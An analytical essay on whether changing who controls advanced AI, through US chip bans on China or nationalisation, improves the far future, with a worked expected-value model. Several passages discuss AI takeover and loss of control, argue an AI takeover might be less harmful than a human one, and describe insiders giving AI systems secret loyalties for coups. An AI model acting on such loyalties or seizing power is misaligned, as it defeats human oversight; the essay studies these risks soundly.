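# Whether Changing Who Controls Advanced AI Predictably Improves the Long-Run Future

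## What it means to shift control of AI and to know whether that is good

Artificial intelligence (AI) may become one of the main sources of economic and military power, and many people care who gets the strongest version first. Governments restrict exports and subsidise their own industries, donors fund particular laboratories, and engineers choose employers, often in the belief that the world will go better if one country or company leads rather than another. Much of the argument concerns the coming years, but some people claim that AI could settle who holds power for centuries, so moving the lead to a better actor now would improve nearly everything afterwards. Whether anyone can know this depends partly on AI and partly on how far ahead people can reason at all.

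A decision before the United States Congress illustrates the problem. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) describes the bills in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months, and it also targets Chinese firms that use such chips remotely in data centres abroad. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips that leave the country. The MATCH Act targets chipmaking machines, chiefly those of the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. None of the bills is law yet. *China's access to Nvidia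 chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke in November of a growing consensus for limits. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) quotes one advocate who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65%.

The chip ban is good for the far future only if all of these conditions hold. It must slow Chinese developers by more than it spurs them to build their own chips, and it must hold up against evasion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate that smugglers already bring computers with Nvidia chips into China. The White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand, as Chris McGuire recounts in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a July 2026 interview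 from the Council on Foreign Relations. The lead gained from the ban must last until AI is powerful enough for it to matter who is ahead, and that lead must turn into lasting power. Whoever holds that power must use it better than whoever would have held it otherwise, and the benefit must outweigh any added risk of disaster from the contest.

### The levers

Export controls affect the gap between countries by withholding something the rival needs. As a related measure, McGuire wants the US government to penalize distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and trains its own model on the answers. McGuire doubts that distillation can be fully stopped, but it copies only part of the training process, so cutting Chinese firms off from American computing power would still hamper the rest. The Trump administration was also reportedly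 considering a ban on Chinese models. In the same month Anthropic, the American laboratory that makes the Claude models, called for tighter export controls to extend the US lead, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

State funding can change the same gap between actors that export controls target. Governments speed up the actor they favour by paying for data centres, power stations or research at home, and use export controls to slow the one they fear. Subsidies also make the whole field move faster, while a chip ban may slow part of it.

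People outside government can also affect which AI companies are ahead, though one person's effect is usually tiny. Researchers do so by choosing where to work, and donors and investors by choosing which company to fund. The competing companies are often in the same country and under the same laws. The reasoning behind these choices, like the reasoning behind the chip ban, depends on the assumption that one competitor would do better with the lead than another.

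In nationalisation, a government takes ownership or direct command of a laboratory. This changes who directs the laboratory, but doesn't necessarily change which country is ahead. In an international project, several governments would build the most capable systems together so that no single state holds the lead. Much would then depend on how the members divide authority over what the systems do.

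These last two levers show why "who leads" is too vague. The *leading actor* is the company, state or coalition with the most capable AI at the time that matters. The *controller* is the person or group whose orders the most capable systems actually follow. They can be the same, and people who favour a particular country or company usually assume that they will be. But a company's board may have nominal authority while a handful of engineers hold the real access, or a president may take over a laboratory that voters thought of as private. A chip ban affects who the leading actor is, but does not directly affect who the controller is.

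### Who is ahead, and by how much

American companies lead in late 2026, with Chinese ones close behind. McGuire counted three American laboratories at the frontier and put China six to eight months behind the United States at the end of July. McGuire also cites a joint assessment by the American and British governments, which found Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, although Moonshot had presented it as comparable to the best of them. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the gap at around six months.

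The US lead looks thinner when measured in test scores, and it seems to be shrinking. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews staff article, reports that the research group Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models 6% behind in June, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% by October. China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in reporting a small gap, but other reports also show the gap shrinking. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called it "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

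When both sides near the top of a test, the gap in scores can shrink even if the follower remains six months behind. The gap in months is the better guide here, since the question is what the leader could do before the follower catches up. Six months is little time to secure anything permanent, unless AI progress becomes very fast. The writer Dan Wang, who studies Chinese technology, doubts that it would be enough. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes Wang's view that China is behind, "but not by years", and that its laboratories could probably follow an American breakthrough closely, as other states followed the United States to the atomic bomb. Roggeveen adds that it would have mattered enormously if Nazi Germany had built the bomb first, but that it is less clear whether coming second or third made much difference during the Cold War.

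### What "good for the far future" means

In this debate, the *long run* means the whole span over which a decision has effects, which could be thousands of years or far longer. The *sign* of an action is positive if taking it makes the future better overall than not taking it, and negative if it makes the future worse, whatever the size of the difference. The sign of the chip ban is positive if the future with the ban is better than the future in which Congress lets the bills die, even if both futures are very good or both are very bad.

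The effects of a change in who leads in AI could easily fade. Companies fail and great powers decline, and the leading actor of 2030 may matter little by 2130. The case for a lasting effect therefore depends largely on *lock-in*, a state in which some values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. If advanced AI makes lock-in possible, who controls it when lock-in occurs could shape the long run. Without lock-in, anyone claiming a lasting benefit needs to explain how else the effect would survive.

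### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers use the word *cluelessness* for the worry that nobody can foresee enough of an action's consequences to compare it with the alternatives. James Lenman used this worry in 2000 to argue against consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to their consequences. Lenman argued that if nearly all of those consequences are unforeseeable, they cannot guide anybody. Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the word covers two quite different situations, and most of the later argument about AI depends on this distinction.

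Greaves's example of *simple cluelessness* is a person who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Stopping shifts both of their schedules by a few seconds for the rest of the day, which delays or hurries other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough for a different sperm to reach the egg. Everything that child later does is then a consequence of stopping. We have no reason to expect these effects to fade, since the number of people affected grows with each generation.

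These effects will not neatly cancel either. If each one adds or subtracts one unit of value at random, the expected distance of the total from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects, it is about 80 units. Helping the old lady does perhaps one unit of good, so nobody can be much more than 50% confident that it will be for the best over all of time.

The unforeseeable effects do cancel in *expected* value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. A reasonable person gives the two stories the same probability, so only the visible benefit of helping affects the comparison.

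That step needs a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to several possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and its general form does give inconsistent answers. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could divide the possibilities into red and not red and give red a probability of one half, or list ten possible colours and give it one tenth. Greaves answers that some narrower version must be right, though nobody has stated it exactly, because people rely on it for coin tosses and statisticians rely on it in medical trials. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves allows. If Yim is right, the problem is quite general, and it is no worse for a vote on chip exports than for a walk home.

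*Complex cluelessness* is harder to dismiss. Greaves illustrates it with charities that hand out bednets against malaria. Evaluators rank these charities highly because there is decent evidence that the nets save young children at low cost. But saving children also affects the size of the population, through the lives they lead, the families they later start, and changes in how many children parents choose to have when fewer die. These effects could well outweigh the benefit to the children themselves. It is unclear whether they are good or bad, because there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few.

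Greaves's three conditions here are that there are reasons to think the wider consequences of one option tend to be substantially better, there are reasons to think the same of the other option, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. The reasoning that worked for the old lady doesn't help, because an argument about overpopulation has no exactly as plausible counterpart on the other side, so we can't justify treating the odds as 50-50.

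The chip ban involves both kinds. A late vote changes when senators and their staff get home, and therefore which children some of them conceive, but this gives no reason to vote either way. Other possible effects do bear on the vote. A longer American lead might keep the most capable systems in a country with elections and independent courts. It might also intensify the rivalry until both sides cut corners on safety, or give the lead to an American controller who abuses it. The evidence for the first possibility comes largely from the history of governments, while the evidence about safety comes largely from engineering, and it is hard to see how to weigh them on a common scale.

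### Beliefs without a single number

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. For example, someone might think the chip ban has a 60% chance of improving the far future. *Imprecise credences* represent a belief by a range of probabilities, or more exactly by a set of probability functions that each fit the evidence about equally well. Suppose a good result counts as +1 and a bad one as −1. At 60%, the expected value of the ban is 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2. If the evidence supports anything between 40% and 70%, the expected value ranges from −0.2 to +0.4, so it could be negative or positive. Under the most permissive rule Greaves considers, either passing or rejecting the ban would then be acceptable, because neither option does better on every probability function in the set. Greaves offers this only as a possible account of complex cluelessness. Orthodox Bayesians, who hold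 that a rational person has a precise probability for everything, would tell the senator to settle on a number and act on it, and Greaves grants that they may be right.

### Three questions that run together

People who argue over chip controls often switch between three questions. One is whether the shift in control is good for the next decade. That question is difficult but ordinary, because people who get it wrong will have a chance to find out. Analysts can test whether Chinese models fall behind in hacking, and investors can see what the ban costs. Faisal notes that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter and that ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

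Whether the shift is good for the far future is a separate question, and good results over one decade are weak evidence about it. A ban could reduce cyberattacks until 2036 but also help entrench a bad controller for much longer. There may well be a fact about which future is better, but no one alive today will live long enough to verify it.

The remaining question is whether anyone can know the answer to the second one. The old lady's case shows that we can't be confident how even small acts will actually turn out, so "know" here means having evidence now that favours either a good or a bad effect in expectation. Someone can doubt that we have such evidence, or even think we should suspend judgement about the far future, and still vote for the chip ban because of what it would do by 2030.

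## A simple model of the judgement, with numbers

Some of the conditions the chip ban has to meet are about probabilities, and others are about how good different futures would be. Putting them into one formula makes it easier to see which ones matter most. Nobody has measured any of the numbers below, and they only show how the answer changes when an input changes.

Suppose that X is the leading actor. There may then be a *loss of control*, in which AI systems act on goals their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct them. If people do keep control, X's present institutions may still govern when somebody makes the decisions that last, such as who owns resources in space. Or X may have changed by then, through a coup, slow decay or reform, so that the people deciding are not the ones X's supporters had in mind. This gives three possible endings, and the expected value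 of X's lead is:

V(X) = q[s·v + (1−s)·u] + (1−q)·w

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that people keep control of AI | 0.8 |
| s | Chance that X's present institutions still govern when lasting decisions are made | 0.5 |
| v | Value of the future if they do | 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B |
| u | Value of the future if those institutions have changed | 0.5 |
| w | Value of the future if people lose control | 0 |

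A value of 1 means roughly the best future people could realistically reach, and 0 means a future no better than the extinction of all life from Earth. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a similar scale and a simpler formula, in which the value of the future is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the expected value of the future if we survive. When w is 0, the formula here has the same form, except that the expression in square brackets splits the value of surviving according to who governs.

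### Two leaders and a push

Two possible leaders, A and B, differ only in v. If A leads and people keep control, the future is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.55. Multiplying by the 0.8 chance that people keep control gives V(A) = 0.44. The same steps for B give 0.45 and V(B) = 0.36, so A is the better leader.

But nobody can choose the leader outright. If A has a 70% chance of leading, the future is worth 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.36, which is 0.416. A's supporters propose a policy, perhaps a subsidy or a chip ban, that would raise A's chance to 75%. If nothing else changed, the future would be worth 0.42.

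But the push may also make everyone hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Suppose this lowers q from 0.8 to 0.79. The drop applies whoever ends up leading, because a system that escapes its developer's control also endangers the developer's rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this shared danger in an economic model of competing laboratories. In the model, a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys what all of them stood to gain, so each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds.

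The future is now worth 0.79 × (0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45), or about 0.415, compared with 0.416 before. The push has made the future slightly worse, even though A is the better leader and is now more likely to lead.

The break-even fall in q is about 0.76 percentage points (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 ÷ 0.525). It is small because the push changes the leader in only 5 cases out of 100, and in those cases it raises the value of a controlled future by only 0.1, from 0.45 to 0.55. Losing control eliminates the whole value of a controlled future, which averages 0.525 after the push. Even a push that made A certain to lead would be worth making only if q fell by less than about 4.4 percentage points.

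This trade-off is older than the current rivalry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can skimp on safety to improve its chance of winning. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each of n teams has an expected payoff of

E[Safety] × [1/n + ((n−1)/n)(1−e)]

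Here E[Safety] is the expected chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster, and e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The ratio of 0.45 to 0.55 in the example corresponds to an enmity of about 0.18. But enmity measures how much a team dislikes losing, while v is supposed to measure how good the future would be for everyone. A government's enmity towards its rival could be close to 1 even when the real difference in v is slight.

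### Changing one input at a time

| Change to the example | Largest fall in q that the push can afford, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| q starts at 0.93 | 0.89 |
| q starts at 0.25 | 0.24 |
| s is 0.9 | 1.3 |
| s is 0.1 | 0.16 |
| w is 0.3 | 1.8 |
| w is −0.5 | 0.39 |

People disagree widely about q. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% to 75%, depending on how much effort governments and companies put into preventing one. The table's two starting values of q are the ends of that range. In both cases the push breaks even when it cuts q by just under 1% of its starting value. So two people can disagree about how dangerous AI is and still agree on whether the push is worthwhile, if they agree on the proportion by which it would lower q.

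That proportion is very hard to estimate. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when three laboratories race and about 4% when a common rule limits their speed, so losing one point looks easy. But a single push is only a small part of a race. Gan also finds that when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partially, so an actor that gives up a push may gain little safety. A push could even raise q. OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, points out that a three-month pause for safety work seems more feasible for a country a year ahead than for one a month ahead. If a chip ban widened the American lead and the leader used that lead for safety work, the ban would be good on both counts.

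So far q has been the same for both leaders, but one of them might be more careful. If A's q stays at 0.8, B becomes the better leader only if its own q exceeds about 0.98. B would have to cut the risk of losing control from 20% to about 2%, which seems difficult. B can make up the difference much more easily when the risk is high. If A's q were 0.5, B would need only about 0.61. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, holds that loss of control is more likely than not under present racing conditions. On that view, a moderate difference in caution could matter more than the difference between A's and B's institutions.

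Lowering s shrinks the gap between A and B, since V(A) − V(B) is q × s × 0.2 in the example. The gap is 0.08 at s = 0.5 and 0.016 at s = 0.1. A better government is worth less if it probably won't be the one that makes the lasting decisions, and how long political systems keep their character is a historical question. Lowering s can't make B the better leader here, because A and B have the same s and u and differ only in v.

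The formula also uses the same u for both actors, which assumes that who led first stops mattering once the institutions have changed. But what follows a failed democracy may differ from what follows a one-party state. If the changed version of A were worth 0.3 and the changed version of B still 0.5, both leads would be worth 0.36 and A would have no advantage. Supporters of A therefore need a view about what A might become, as well as about what it is today.

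Setting w at 0 treats every loss of control as a total loss. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that AI systems that seized power would do less harm than a person who used AI to seize it. Davidson argues that training rewards AI systems for kindness far more consistently than evolution rewarded humans, and that a person willing to take over the world is likely to be unusually selfish or cruel. He accepts in part the objection that an AI system willing to take over is one whose training has already gone wrong. A takeover by a person belongs under u, so if Davidson is right, w might be higher than some of the outcomes that make up u. The push could then lower q by more and still do good on balance. If w were 0.525, the average value of a controlled future after the push, a fall in q would do no harm.

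But w could also be negative. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a game between two states that can each race or pause. It measures the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely, and lets the harm be larger. With a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, each state's best choice switches from racing to pausing once that harm is large enough. Less harm is needed for this switch when winning brings a smaller advantage over the loser. Similarly, the smaller the difference between A and B, the less risk is worth taking to make A the leader.

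The break-even point depends on the size of that difference relative to the value of controlled futures in general. Forethought's illustrative figure for the value of the future if we survive is 10%, much lower than the 0.52 that controlled futures average in the example before the push. If v and u both shrank in proportion, the break-even point would not move. But suppose that A's v is 0.2, B's is 0 and u is 0.1. The absolute difference between A and B is the same as before, but the push now breaks even if it lowers q by 3.2 points. So a person who thinks that most futures fall far short of what is possible, and that B's would be nearly worthless, has a reason to accept more risk to favour A.

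### A range for v

Nobody knows v precisely enough to give it a single number. OscarD concludes that life in a future where the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) dominated AI might be fairly good, but that this future would miss the much greater value that continued moral progress could bring. Wei Dai, who replied in a comment, "may actually slightly prefer a CCP-dominated AI future" and says that harsh beliefs about eternal punishment are also more common in the West. They disagree about whether A's v is higher than B's at all, and refining the other inputs would not settle that.

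Suppose A's v could be anything from 0.45 to 0.75 and B's anything from 0.25 to 0.55. With the other inputs as before, V(A) − V(B) ranges from −0.04 to +0.20. Most of that range favours A, but someone with imprecise credences assigns no probabilities within it, so they can't average over it and say that A is better in expectation. The sign of the push's effect is then unclear, even if the push doesn't change q.

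That result depends on combining A's worst case with B's best, but some doubts affect both actors. If any government would probably treat digital minds badly, for example, both values of v are lower and the difference hardly changes. Only doubts that affect one actor more than the other can reverse their ranking, so a wide range for each v does not by itself show that we are clueless about which is better.

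### Missing terms

The formula leaves out war, and a small chance of war could matter as much as q. If the push left q at 0.8 but added a 1% chance of a war that destroyed all future value, the added risk would outweigh the gain from a better leader. Few wars would be that destructive, and OscarD finds the effect of an AI lead on the risk of war "murky", because a rival that is far behind might give up or become desperate.

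The formula also treats leading as all or nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race would necessarily gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate the rest of the world. Suppose there is only a one in four chance that it matters who leads, and that otherwise a controlled future is worth 0.52 whoever leads. The push is then worthwhile only if it lowers q by less than about 0.2 points.

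There may also be several controllers at once. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a scenario with three leading American companies and a Chinese one, each with its own AI systems. Kokotajlo would like several companies and countries to reach the frontier together, so that nobody has a monopoly. The outcome would then depend on how they bargain or fight, and no single actor's institutions would determine v.

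Multiplying q by an average value also assumes that q and the value of the future are unrelated. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best one, while the badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. A prevented catastrophe would then probably have happened in the badly run world, so the future saved is worth only 1.9% on average, not the 10% you get by averaging the two worlds equally. If a push adds risk mainly in worlds that were already going badly, it does less harm than the worked example implies.

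Adding a term to the model could account for each of these known gaps, but not for effects that nobody has thought of. Those effects could be larger than the 0.004 that the push gains when q stays the same.

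## How a lead in AI could become lasting power, and in whose hands

A lead of a few months can shape the far future only if four things happen in turn. AI must speed up the research that improves AI, and the leader must pull further ahead as it does. That lead must then become a decisive strategic advantage, and whoever holds the advantage must use it to make some values or institutions last. If each step has a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 24%. That is close to the one in four chance in the last section, at which the push could justify very little added risk.

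### From faster research to a wider gap

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year and AI research effort by at least 25-fold, measured by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. The 25-fold figure comes from models of a given ability becoming about ten times more efficient to run each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI research effort equals human effort, the total would therefore grow far faster than it ever has. Although research also needs experiments and equipment, which are harder to speed up, they think a decade with such AI would more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress.

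Progress could be faster still if AI kept finding better ways to build AI without needing more chips. This loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Otherwise the gains shrink with each generation of models and the speed-up fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a self-sustaining loop is about as likely as not. Whether the loop sustains itself matters for who leads, because a company could run it inside its own data centres without waiting for suppliers.

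A tenfold speed-up in technological progress doesn't by itself make a six-month lead decisive. A follower on the same path would be about five years behind at the last century's pace, and an army with five-year-old weapons can still do terrible damage. With a hundredfold speed-up, the same lead would equal fifty years of progress, and an air force from 1925 would have had no chance against one from 1975.

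MacAskill and Moorhouse also give an example in which the leader's economy grows ever larger relative to the follower's. Suppose that an economy's size at time t is e^(t^n), and that A is on the same path as B but has a head start of c. A is then larger than B by a factor of

e^((t+c)^n − t^n)

If n = 1, growth is exponential, as it roughly has been in recent history, and the ratio of A to B stays constant. With a head start of c = 1, A is always 2.7 times as large as B. If n = 2, the growth rate itself rises, and the same head start makes the ratio e^(2t+1). A is about 20 times as large as B at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2, even though B never slows down.

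These numbers depend on how long the head start is compared with the period of accelerating growth. If c is 0.1 instead of 1, A is only 1.2 times as large at t = 1 and 1.5 times at t = 2. Growth also might not accelerate. Tom Davidson, who uses similar curves in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration even from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people at nearly all mental work.

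### The first project as a world government

*AGI and World Government* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2026) considers what such growth could mean politically. Whichever project builds the first AGI must decide what rules it follows, and who has the last word when the rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then control the AGI and its successors. If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, the project would soon have *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person. The paper suggests that the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The project would in effect be a world government, perhaps without anyone having planned it. It could still choose to give power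 back, but nobody could force it to.

How likely this is depends on how fast AI progress is, how long it lasts and how concentrated it is. If progress is slow, other countries have time to respond. If it is fast but soon stalls, the leader may never get far enough ahead to overpower anyone. And if the project depends on outsiders for chips or factories, those outsiders can demand a share of the gains or stop the work. MacAskill and Hadshar argue only that current evidence can't rule out progress that is very fast, sustained and concentrated, and they also consider a world in which competitors soon catch up. That possibility of rapid, concentrated progress is a good reason to plan for a single dominant project, even though their argument does little to show that one is likely.

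### What could stop a lead from becoming dominance

Rivals have so far caught up quickly. Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months for open models, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months since January. The lag is longer on some tests. It is six to seven months on hacking and related skills, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests, which developers can't easily prepare for, and four to six months on public ones.

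If these gaps persist and progress stays at its present pace, no leader will have a monopoly for long, and it will matter much less who leads. But if progress speeds up, each month of delay will leave the follower further behind in capability. These figures also cover only released models, and a laboratory in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have good reason not to release its best systems.

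Copying is also the main reason Davidson doubts that one country could outgrow all the others. He notes that OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that more computing power improved its performance. Anyone who buys a new chip or robot can take it apart to learn how it works. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots, which would then be in Germany. American companies would compete with one another to make such deals. Less knowledge might leak once AI systems do the research in a closed data centre, since few people would know enough to give much away.

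Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely to happen if the United States and its allies extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. It could also happen after a coup by a small group that wants to dominate. So a leader that reaches dominance is more likely than other leaders to have sought it. Someone who favours A because of how its government behaves today should ask how A would behave after working to keep its technology from spreading.

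Trade and supply chains make it harder for a leader to outgrow the rest of the world combined. Countries that trade with one another grow as one large economy, so in Davidson's model the leader must start with more than half of world output to succeed. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise that to about 70% if it had an effect like the industrial revolution's, when Britain's share of world output grew eightfold. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

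No country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson suggests that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third while the United States rediscovered what ASML knows about making chips. He thinks a country leading in AI might accept this if growth were so fast that output recovered within weeks. Until growth was that fast, other countries would have some power over the leader. MacAskill and Hadshar note that these countries could threaten to withhold essential chipmaking components unless the leader gave them access to its model's weights. If such threats worked, several countries would share control, and it would matter less which of them was first. The threats would work less well if software drove the intelligence explosion, because the leader could use chips it already had.

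Industrial capacity could change which actor leads. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots will eventually build more robots, so industrial output doubles every few years or even months. Authoritarian countries might expand faster, because they can make their people save and reinvest more, or because they care less about environmental rules. Power could then shift away from democracies, perhaps decisively. If so, a policy that lengthens the American lead in software might affect who leads only until industrial capacity matters more.

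A state that can still destroy the leader's cities with nuclear weapons doesn't have to obey the leader, however small its economy. To dominate such a state, the leader would need a way around those weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the possibility of missile defences so effective that a state could strike first without fearing retaliation. They add that a military power might attack early if it expected a rival to develop such defences. Nuclear deterrence therefore makes an AI lead less likely to become world domination, but it creates a risk of war when deterrence is about to fail. MacAskill and Hadshar also worry that countries outside the first project might steal its model, neglect safety or launch attacks if they feared a world government. The leader could reduce that danger by sharing the benefits of AGI and credibly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty.

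### From dominance to lock-in

Dominant powers have always declined eventually. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove many of the causes of decline. Rulers die, and they can't choose exactly what the next generation will value or leave behind institutions that reliably do what they wanted. Even a secure ruler may lose power to a foreign rival or to the effects of a new technology.

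MacAskill takes his main mechanism from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make extreme kinds of lock-in technically feasible. A power that dominated the world and wanted to preserve a constitution could train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. The power could then either let the AGI govern or build all military and police machines to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. As newer systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

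Other technologies could keep a ruler's values in place without a constitution. A ruler might live indefinitely, through medicine or as a digital copy. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the government and army with copies of himself. If most new minds are digital, their makers can choose what those minds want, so a dictator might design citizens who sincerely approve of the regime and never need watching. People might also alter their own minds, for example to make their religious faith unshakeable.

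A government wouldn't need to solve all this at the start. If it could make itself secure for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Lock-in could happen through these mechanisms, but each requires someone who wants it and AI that does what its makers intend. As evidence that people would want it, MacAskill points to the long history of purges and of leaders extending their own rule. He expects a fairly moderate fall this century, of about a third, in the variance of how good the long-run future might be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. Even a world dictator might later reform or give up power.

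Lock-in could also happen with several powers instead of a single ruler, because each could keep its territory indefinitely if defending became much easier than attacking. MacAskill thinks star systems might be this easy to defend, so the way people first divide them up could matter for a very long time. Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took most of the solar system's resources while ahead could make a temporary economic lead permanent.

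But a country with 60% of the world economy might get only 60% of those resources. In the last section's example, a controlled future under present institutions was worth 0.6 if A governed and 0.4 if B did. Suppose the leader gets 60% of the resources, the other gets 40%, and each contributes value in proportion to its share. The future is then worth 0.52 if A leads and 0.48 if B leads. The difference is 0.04, a fifth of the 0.2 difference if the leader took everything.

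Lock-in would make the effects of a lead last, but that doesn't show whether they would be good. MacAskill finds it hard to defend the view that we can't know the value of different human futures and should therefore concentrate on preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people. AI systems that took over would probably go on to build a civilisation, so calling a takeover bad for the long run means judging that civilisation to be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason to allow that judgement but rule out a comparison between American and Chinese dominance. He has a point against anyone who rejects such comparisons on principle, but a person can have good evidence about one comparison and almost none about the other, especially if human futures resemble each other more than they resemble a future run by AI.

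### Who would give the orders

If the first project belongs to a private company, MacAskill and Hadshar think that company is less likely to end up ruling the world than a government would be. The government of its home country starts with much more force, can watch what the company does, and can seize control once the company looks too powerful. The company would also have to use its AI to build factories and machines very quickly. In Davidson's example, it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. To surpass the rest of the world's $400 trillion, it would need to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson estimated that capital would double about once a year after AGI, though he later came to think that growth fast enough to overtake the rest of the world was more plausible.

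MacAskill and Hadshar expect a government to intervene if a private project gets close to this kind of power, so nationalisation might happen even if nobody plans it. They worry that the government would act hastily and without other countries, whose involvement could help prevent autocracy. If the government left the project alone, the AI might obey the chief executive, who could outwit the board or start ignoring it.

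After a government takeover in the United States, the orders might come from the president, a few officials and the engineers who have access to the systems. People who favour an American lead because they trust Congress and the courts therefore need some reason to think those institutions could still constrain this group.

Rulers have always needed other people's help, which makes power harder to keep. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even a dictator relies on supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can desert. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were AI systems that followed every order would not have this problem. An elected leader could also use such systems to stay in office illegally, which political scientists call a self-coup.

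Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar study these dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state or chief executive might openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Insiders might give systems a secret loyalty that nobody notices until later. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves, which would give them an enormous advantage in planning and persuasion. In each case AI replaces people who could have refused to take part.

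A coup of this kind would change who controls advanced AI without changing which country leads. Those who seized power would gain more in a country far ahead of its rivals, so a policy that extends a country's lead may strengthen the motive for a coup there. They would also have to rely on AI systems that few people could check, which could make it easier for those systems to take power themselves.

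### Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

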